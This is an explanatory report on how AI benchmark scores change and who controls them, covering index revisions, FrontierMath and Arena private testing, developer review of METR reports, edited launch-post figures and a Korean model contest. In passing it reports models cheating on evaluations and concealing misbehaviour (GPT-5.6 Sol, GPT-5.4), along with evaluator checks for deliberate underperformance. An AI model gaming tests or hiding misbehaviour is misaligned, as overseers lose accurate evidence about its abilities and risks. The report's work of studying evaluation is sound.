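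Astra's score therefore went from 61 to 53 to 57 in less than eight weeks, though neither change meant that the model itself had become worse or better. The revisions that lowered its score to 53 also lowered Sol's from 61 to 47.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0, which it describes as a single scale for comparing models released years apart. The Progress Index uses item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, to estimate each model's ability from whichever tests it was run on. Readers now have to check both the index and the version a number comes from.

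### What readers need after each kind of revision

Every revision should come with its date, the reason for it, the old and new scores for every model, and access to the old version. METR and Artificial Analysis met these requirements to different degrees.

| What readers need | METR's new tasks, January | METR's corrected formula, March | Artificial Analysis's version 4.2, September |
|---|---|---|---|
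| Date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | Yes | Yes, in a later article | Yes |
| Old and new values | For retested models | In a chart, for all models | New values only |
| Old version | Scores and data still online | Old values only in the chart | Old weights listed, but no old scores |

After correcting a formula, the evaluator should recalculate every model's score at once from the stored results and stop using the old values. It should keep them visible and mark them as superseded, because people who cited them need to know how far off those values were.

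New tasks require new runs, so the evaluator may be unable to update every model's score. It should then run some models on both the old and new tasks, as METR did, and name the models that have only an old score. Changing the tasks and the software in separate steps shows which change affected the results.

When the weights change, the evaluator can publish every model's score under both the old and new versions the same day. This takes almost no extra work for models that have already been run on all the tests. Otherwise, the earlier score can be hard to verify later. Artificial Analysis appears to have replaced the launch-day text of its Astra article with a version dated 9 September. The new text gives a score of 53 and omits the original 61, so Willison's quotation is now better evidence of the first score than the company's own article.

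Some users have started to keep their own records. The researcher Sebastian Raschka lists index scores in an online gallery of model designs, with separate fields for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 and the date he collected them. On 2 November, the gallery included 87 models with a page on Artificial Analysis's site, but only 15 of them had a total for version 5.0, and the other 72 had an older score at best (Raschka, 2026). Raschka also could not always reproduce the official total from the published test scores, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating in the index when it adds the model, while the rating on the model's page can still change.

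If a company revised its weights on a fixed timetable, readers would have less reason to suspect that it had changed them to suit a particular model. But an index can go out of date between revisions, which was Artificial Analysis's reason for acting quickly in September. The company could avoid most of that problem by publishing the new weights in advance and running both versions side by side for a month or two. Developers might use the notice to concentrate on the tests with the largest weights, but they can already do that as soon as a new version comes out.

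## How to keep model developers from deciding what is published

Artificial Analysis had to answer suspicions that it had changed its index because of an OpenAI model. Developers also have more direct ways to affect an independent score without anyone falsifying a number. A developer may pay for a benchmark or own its questions. It decides who can test a model before release and through which interface, and it may have the right to review the evaluator's text. On some leaderboards, it can privately test several versions of a model and list only the best.

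A developer has the least influence when its model is already public and the evaluator owns the questions and pays for the run. For example, METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without involving either developer. Developers have far more influence over evaluations that rely on unreleased models or internal evidence, because nobody else can see these without their agreement.

### OpenAI's funding and ownership of FrontierMath

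OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that formed the core of FrontierMath. It has the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

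The public learned this late. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company as a sponsor. Epoch asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only shortly before OpenAI previewed o3 in December. Epoch then named OpenAI in its paper, but didn't explain OpenAI's ownership and access until January 2025, a month after OpenAI published its 25% score for o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

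OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise. A developer with the answers can also benefit without training on them, by scoring many versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that does best.

OpenAI receives the statements of the 50 held-out problems but not the solutions, so it can't mark its models' answers automatically, although it could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. The held-out set can also reveal a leak, because a model that has learned the answers to the other problems should do worse on these. Epoch was still finalising the set in January.

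With 50 problems, however, the comparison can detect only large effects. Suppose a model would score 60% without leaked answers, and leaks raise its score on the other 250 problems to 70%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 250) ≈ 7.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the leaks raised the score to 85%, the 25-point gap would be more than three standard errors.

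Epoch has used its right to publish. In April 2025 it reported a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, and in June 2026 it ranked a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, first. These results are better evidence of Epoch's freedom to publish than its own summary of the contract.

The limit on sharing also restricts who can check for errors. A university would have needed OpenAI's permission to see the answer keys and recheck them. Epoch's audit eventually found errors in 42% of the problems.

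### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model rated *A* beats one rated *B* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

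*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers tested many unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. They saw the scores in private and did not have to make every version public. In early 2025 the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true one by chance, and the developer picks the variant with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected highest error among *N* variants, in standard errors, is

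E = ∫ *x* · *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*. For ten variants this is 1.54. On average, then, the best of ten equally good variants scores about one and a half standard errors above their true level.

For *n* votes against equally strong opponents with precisely known ratings, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The table uses these values.

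| Equally good variants | Expected excess, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. A 17-point advantage adds only about 2.4 percentage points to a model's chance of winning a comparison with an otherwise equal model, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

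### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena responded, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise, so the response doesn't answer the objection.

Arena's argument about the size of the effect was stronger. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The study's simulation had suggested much larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. The result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. They also couldn't measure how much Meta gained, because they had no access to its private variants' scores.

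Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if it had capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025.

Arena also argued that private tests help developers find their best model, which is a fair point when the variants differ in quality. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may reflect quality. But the higher score still includes some luck, and the version that Arena's voters prefer isn't necessarily better at other work.

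If Arena discards the votes from the private test and uses only votes cast after release, the expected bias disappears. If it combines 1,000 private-test votes with 2,000 new ones, about a third of the bias remains, so the 17-point bias from choosing the best of ten falls to about 6 points.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Some of the other rules have become stricter:

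- Arena marks the score of every model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 it had promised this only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel.
- Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.
- A developer that offers a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version.
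- Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired from the voting.

These rules deal with lucky scores reasonably well, although they don't specify how many new votes are enough (Arena promised 2,000 in 2025) or whether the old ones still count. Outsiders still can't see how many variants a developer tried. Arena could print that number beside each score so that readers could estimate the likely bias.

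The same calculation applies to any evaluator that lets a developer choose among finished runs. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, as in the earlier FrontierMath example, publishing the best of ten runs raises the published score by 6 points on average. ARC Prize tells developers that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback.

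### OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR states that the review did not lead it to change the report's conclusions or tone.

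Despite this informal understanding, OpenAI had the legal power to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI's power over publication covered an important part of METR's report. METR's judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also gave METR a version of Sol without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and information about internal incidents. If this material had led METR to a more alarming conclusion, OpenAI might have been able to stop METR from publishing it.

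The published report describes a model that cheats and conceals misbehaviour, which supports METR's account that the review was light. METR has also publicly criticised a partner's work. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it relied on (METR, 2026). But readers see only the reports that passed a review, so they can't tell how often a developer has blocked something, or whether an evaluator has softened a draft in advance to avoid a dispute.

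METR had better terms for a larger project earlier in the year, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR reported that they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this helps readers judge how much of the reasoning is missing.

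### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November study of AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

The OpenAI agreement put some of METR's conclusions at risk of being withheld, while the Anthropic agreement mainly restricted the evidence METR could publish. The Anthropic agreement is better for readers because they at least learn what the evaluator thinks, but they still have to take the reasoning on trust. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. A second expert who saw the same evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion.

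METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that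 there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee that could read them in confidence.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers would show evaluators less without confidentiality. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check a report for accidental disclosures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private: malicious actors could use some of it, and other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators also keep some material private, such as test sets.

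The main drawback is that other researchers can't challenge or improve the evaluator's methods. Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster, made this case in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the redacted study came out. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect.

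Confidentiality is a good reason to remove specific facts that a competitor or attacker could use, but not to block a conclusion. It hardly applies to ordinary benchmark scores for public models, because any customer could measure them with the same questions.

Byrne's request suggests a workable compromise for the harder cases, which is to show the full evidence to a second reader in confidence. A parliamentary committee can check whether a company is hiding something embarrassing, but a second technical evaluator would be more useful for judging whether METR interpreted ambiguous data well.

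### Control over access and the interface

A developer can also prevent a result by refusing evaluators access to its model. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, though this doesn't show that Anthropic feared the result. Evaluators know that a developer can refuse next time, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

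METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that METR would publish the results and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Holding no shares removes a financial motive, but METR still depends on Anthropic for continued access.

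OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that an evaluator state whether the test is meant to show the most a model can do, how it compares with others, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator's report should also give the harness, tools, budget and number of attempts, and explain how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

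The playbook's advice is mostly good, and some of it works against OpenAI's commercial interest. To show why evaluators need to check for cheating, the playbook cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which human review roughly halved the estimated time horizon.

OpenAI gains more influence over the test by asking evaluators to run its models at least once in its Codex harness and giving them guidance on getting the strongest performance. This is reasonable because a weak set-up can hide a dangerous ability. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. But the same advice tends to raise scores that OpenAI can advertise. An evaluator can follow it and also run the model in a common harness, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra.

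OpenAI's playbook doesn't address who should pay evaluators, whether developers may edit a report, or who decides whether it is published. It lists details to disclose, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but doesn't specify who judges those concerns. An evaluator could therefore follow all of its advice and still be unable to publish an unfavorable result.

### Safeguards and what outsiders can check

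ARC Prize has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. It accepts money and computing credits from AI companies and publicly names all its donors. Sponsors can't see hidden items or have a result changed or delayed. Board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or future jobs at any company whose models ARC Prize tests, and they must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing its results. Three academics, from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia University, review the policy and the methods.

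Outsiders can read the donor list, but they can't tell whether a board member with shares in a company stayed out of a decision, because the policy doesn't require ARC Prize to announce recusals. The size of a gift matters as well as the donor's name. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $359,000 at retail prices, so free credits could be worth more than many cash donations.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What outsiders can check |
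|---|---|---|
| Donor disclosure | Hidden funding | The published list, but not whether it is complete |
| Recusal | Decisions by people with a stake in the developer | Nothing, unless the evaluator announces each case |
| Academic panel | Biased methods | Who is on it, but not what it advised |
| Right to publish, agreed in advance | A veto on unwelcome results | The contract terms, if public, and any unfavourable results |
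| Held-out items | Training on known answers or selecting models with them | The score on those items, if published separately |
| Fixed deadline | Delay at the developer's request | The dates of release and publication |
| Redaction statement | Unannounced cuts | That cuts exist and what they broadly concern |
| New votes after release | Lucky scores from private tests | The "preliminary" label and the part of the voting data that Arena releases |

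A deadline is the easiest safeguard to verify, since anyone can compare two dates, but it can't force a developer to grant early access.

An evaluator should secure the right to publish before the first run, when neither side knows the score, because that right matters most when the result is bad. The agreement could give the developer a fixed period, such as two weeks, to mark confidential facts. The evaluator would then publish its conclusions and note what was left out. It should also publish the clause that sets these terms.

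Evaluators should refuse a contract that prevents them from naming their sponsor. Epoch accepted such a term for FrontierMath, so for the benchmark's first weeks readers had no reason to ask who had access to the answers.

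## How to compare models when scores have changed or are missing

Most people open a leaderboard to find out which of two models is better, but the scores may come from different versions of a benchmark, different harnesses or different months, or one may be missing. Six checks catch the common mistakes in comparing them.

1. Make sure both scores come from the same version of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier and about 73% on the second.
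2. Match the harness and the reasoning effort. The Next Web admitted comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol across different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, and a follow-up article on the site had used the same scores to describe Astra as level with people.
3. Find out how the evaluator counted refusals, fallbacks and cheating. This choice alone separates Claude Fable 5's two GPQA Diamond scores, 93% and 56%.
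4. Compare the gap between the models with its margin of error.
5. If a score is missing, look for the reason before concluding anything from the gap.
6. Write down the version and the date, and save a copy of the page. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, treats each score as belonging to one version of a model in one setup, and recommends a new run whenever a provider changes the model it serves.

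Scores from different tests can still show which of two models is better if the higher-scoring model was tested under harder conditions. For example, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Sol scored 38.3% even with its reasoning retained and on public games that are probably easier, so Astra is clearly the better player of the two.

A missing score should not be counted as zero. Suppose model A averages 60% over five equally weighted tests, while model B averages 64% over four of them, with no result for the fifth. B would need 44% on the fifth test to match A overall. If similar models usually score 70% on that test, B is probably ahead. It is also reasonable to compare them on only the four tests they share, as long as nobody chose to skip the fifth because B would do badly on it.

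### Comparing two models item by item

When two models have answered the same questions, their totals leave out useful information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one student gets 50% on this year's exam and another got 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the 10-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

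Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions, with these results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 112 | 18 |
| A wrong | 6 | 64 |

Model A scores 65% and model B scores 59%. Someone who knows only these totals would calculate standard errors of 3.4 and 3.5 points for the scores, and √(3.4² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points for the difference. The 6-point gap is 1.2 times that standard error, so it could easily be chance.

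Models A and B had the same result on 176 of the 200 questions, so those questions can't show which model is better. On the other 24, A won 18 times and B won six. If the models were equally good, each of those 24 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 2.3% of the time. A is probably the better model on questions of this kind.

McNemar's test is a standard approximation to this calculation. If *b* is the number of items that only A got right and *c* the number that only B got right, the formula in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

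χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here the formula gives 11²/24, or 5.0, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The result can be much weaker with the same totals. If A had solved 50 questions that B missed, and B had solved 38 that A missed, the scores would still be 65% and 59%, but the formula would give 11²/88, or 1.4.

For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the standard error of the difference:

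SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual items. The more the models agree on which items are hard, the smaller the error. In the first example ρ is 0.75 and the error falls to 2.4 points. In the second it is 0.07 and the error hardly changes.

Wang applied this to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For a typical pair of models scoring around 50%, the smallest gap that counts as significant falls from 11 points to 8 when the models are compared question by question. Averaging each model's repeated runs as well lowers the gap to between 2 and 4 points.

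Most leaderboards don't publish results for individual items, so readers can't calculate the item-by-item error of the difference between two models' scores. Wang's analysis of more than 100,000 pairs of models found that, on many benchmarks, this error is about the same as the ordinary error of one model's score, which readers can use as a rough substitute. On FrontierMath's 41 hardest private problems, a score of 73% has an error of 7 points, so a lead of less than about 14 points is weak evidence that one model is better.

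A ranking doesn't show whether the gaps between models are statistically significant. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% on 268 questions, Gemini Flash 18.4% and GPT-5.2 10.6%. McNemar's test found no significant difference between Opus and Gemini (*p* = 0.24), but a significant one between Opus and GPT-5.2 (*p* < 0.001).

Evaluators could publish a pass or fail for each item without revealing secret questions, by identifying each question only by a number. The Ukrainian grammar study released the results of all 19 of its models on every item, so anyone can recompute its tables without running a model. Testing every pair of models on a long leaderboard will probably turn up some differences that are due to chance. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and at the 5% significance threshold about nine or ten of those would look different even if all the models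 were equal.

### OpenAI's changes to its GPT-6 Astra launch post

A careful comparison can still go wrong if someone changes the numbers without notice. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that five metrics had changed. By the next evening some had changed again.

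| Metric | Model | First copy | Changed to | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | Under review |
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported |
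| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

The changes to the hallucination, mathematics and coding metrics made Astra look better, though the first two did so only temporarily. The changes to ExploitBench and HealthBench helped other models. The Next Web sees a pattern that mostly favours Astra, but a split of three metrics to two is weak evidence of a pattern.

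The mathematics scores show how much an edit can matter. Each score corresponds to a whole number of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's second version. Astra had 40 right in all three copies, while Fable 5.1 went from 36 to 32 and then to 34. If Fable 5.1 also failed the one problem that Astra failed, the models disagreed on four problems in the first copy, all in Astra's favour. Equally good models would produce such a one-sided split 13% of the time. The figure falls to 0.8% for the eight problems in the second copy and is 3% for the six in the third. Within about three hours, the edits turned a lead that could have been luck into one that was very unlikely to be luck, although neither model had changed.

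OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. This explanation is believable for the small changes but less convincing for Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points. OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself, so a switch between two published figures is a more likely cause of that drop.

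OpenAI did give a specific reason for considering a return to 5.5% on ExploitBench. The 11.5% came from a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy for Sol. (The internal version of this cybersecurity test uses only recent software flaws. On the original ExploitBench, Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so readers have to watch the names as well as the numbers.)

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Fortune that a company can do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. They had no direct evidence that OpenAI had done it. The hallucination rate returned to 4.2%, which counts against their suspicion, although press questions may have prompted that reversal.

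Their other criticism is easier to confirm. OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, doesn't give the number of items in the internal hallucination test. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would mean 22 fewer errors among 1,000 items but about two fewer among 100. Without the number of items, readers can't judge whether the change was larger than random variation.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores shifted just before a launch, because the model version, harness and grading are often still changing then. He proposed that companies report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. The line "5.5% to 11.5%, higher reasoning effort" could have explained the ExploitBench figure. OpenAI already keeps a record of this kind for Astra's system card and could do the same for its launch posts.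 In an entry dated 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

### Do developers report their scores accurately?

The most direct check is Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for the best models of eight developers. It found no significant differences, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test allowed gaps of several points. Epoch treated its own score as the true value and checked whether the published score was within about two standard errors of it. The largest gap was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and scored 67.0% in Epoch's test. Epoch's standard error for that model was 2.8 points, so Meta could have overstated the score by 5 points and still passed.

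That standard error comes largely from the choice of questions. But the developer and Epoch presumably used the same 198 questions, so most of this uncertainty cancels out, as it does when two models are compared on the same test. If each of the seven scores from developers is paired with Epoch's score for the same model, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

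Developers' scores therefore probably run about a point high on this benchmark, although seven pairs is a small sample. Developers can get higher scores without dishonesty because they know which prompt and settings suit their models. A one-point excess matters only when two models are almost tied. Epoch tested one model per developer, released between 2023 and 2025, on one simple benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about agent tests in 2026.

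### When rankings survive a change in scores

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over to new data and absolute scores don't. His evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a related test in which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new set of ImageNet questions, but the order of the models stayed almost the same.

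Hardt does not think this stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that developers train on different collections of text, and a weaker model may have seen more material like the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same practice data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, ordinary testing ranked models inconsistently on two related sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings became much more alike after every model had adapted to the test format.

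Hardt's other reason is that combining rankings can have odd effects. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three tests and loses to it on the third, and an index gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. A leads 2 to 1. Two weak models are then added. They lose to both A and B on the first two tests but beat A on the third, where B still comes first. B now leads A 7 to 6, although neither model's answers have changed. An index that averages percentages avoids this problem, but its ranking still depends on the weights, as Artificial Analysis's revisions showed.

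In recent results, language models' rankings sometimes held and sometimes shifted when a benchmark or its scoring changed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that most models' scores changed but their order largely survived. FrontierMath's ranking also stayed similar after Epoch corrected the benchmark. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark on materials research, randomly resampled its problems 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. But a change of judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third to first on Omni-MATH-2, and corrections to GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom to second.

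*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on summaries of legal texts with three versions of the prompt. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.68, so about 84 of every 100 pairs of models kept their order. More specific prompts raised all the scores. The best and worst groups stayed apart, and the models that changed places were mostly in the middle, where scores were close.

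A ranking seems to stay the same when a change makes the test harder or easier for every model by a similar amount. It may change when some models are affected more than others, as can happen with a new answer format, judge, harness or set of weights, or when models are nearly tied. On an older materials benchmark, two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9%, while *FrontierMat* put them 18.7 points apart. A leaderboard is most useful for sorting models into broad groups, and the order of neighbouring models within a group deserves little weight.

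### South Korea's foundation-model contest

In August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had to drop one of four teams from a government programme to develop national AI models. It based the decision partly on a ranking that changed depending on the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the entrants on its Intelligence Index, then at version 4.1.1. 서 (2026) reported the index scores in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, and the ministry published the final totals two weeks later.

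| Team | Intelligence Index | Final total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif, the last company to join the contest, led the index by ten points but was still eliminated. The index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. A benchmark from a Korean government agency was worth 15, ratings by ten experts 35 and ratings by users 25, and Motif came last on all three. *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* (정, 2026) reports that on 18 August the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, acknowledged Motif's striking result on the global benchmark but said it had rated lower on usability, which carried considerable weight.

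Motif objected that the ministry had shrunk Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about four points. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), an opinion column for ZDNet Korea, defends the smaller gap as a sensible allowance for an uncertain index. Converting a score out of 100 into one out of 25 divides every gap by four, so the conversion alone would turn a 16-point lead into a four-point one.

The choice of conversion mattered, though. The ministry could have given the highest index score all 25 points and the other teams a proportional share. Assuming each team's actual points were about a quarter of its index score, Motif would then have finished with about 79 points and LG with about 78, and LG would have been eliminated. Both rules are defensible, which is a good reason to choose and publish one before anyone sees the scores.

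The index and the ministry also measured different things. 이 points out that the index tests models only in English, while the Korean agency's benchmark covers Korean. LG had the highest benchmark score in the contest's first round, 33.6 out of 40, but the lowest index score in the second. 이 supports including user and expert ratings, but criticises the reliance on written judgments from ten experts, which are hard to reproduce. 이 would prefer measured success rates on practical tasks.

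A dispute about training made Motif's index score harder to interpret. In *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, 서 (2026) cites industry sources who say that AfterQuery, an American data company, approached the entrants around July and offered data and methods to raise particular benchmark scores. 이 writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied any special training to raise its score, and nobody has established wrongdoing.

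The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Critics replied that the company sees only a model's answers and can't tell from them what data the developer used. They are right, but checking the answers still has some value, since answers copied from a test would often be recognisable.

Motif's results could mean that the model was trained for the index, or that it was trained honestly but is better at English reasoning and coding than at serving Korean users. Either kind of model would do well on the index and worse elsewhere. Private questions that AfterQuery could not have seen would better distinguish the two explanations. In his interview with 장, George Cameron of Artificial Analysis argued that using ten different tests, some of them private, makes it hard to gain much by training for one. That protection was weaker in August,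 when private tests made up only about a fifth of the index.

After the dispute, the ministry began reviewing the third-round criteria with the three remaining teams. Members of two of those teams told 서 that the benchmark share could or should change, and one wanted it lower. They had an interest in a change because their companies had scored below Motif on the index. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to choose two finalists at the end of the year.

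### How corrections affect trust

No survey, experiment or procurement study appears to have measured whether people trust a leaderboard more or less after it corrects a score. In the closest studies, researchers asked about benchmarks in general.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided not to. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models, but those in product and policy jobs often found scores inadequate for real decisions. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score didn't guarantee its use. If buyers generally behave this way, an error that lowers a score may be more harmful than one that raises it, because buyers don't reconsider models they have ruled out.

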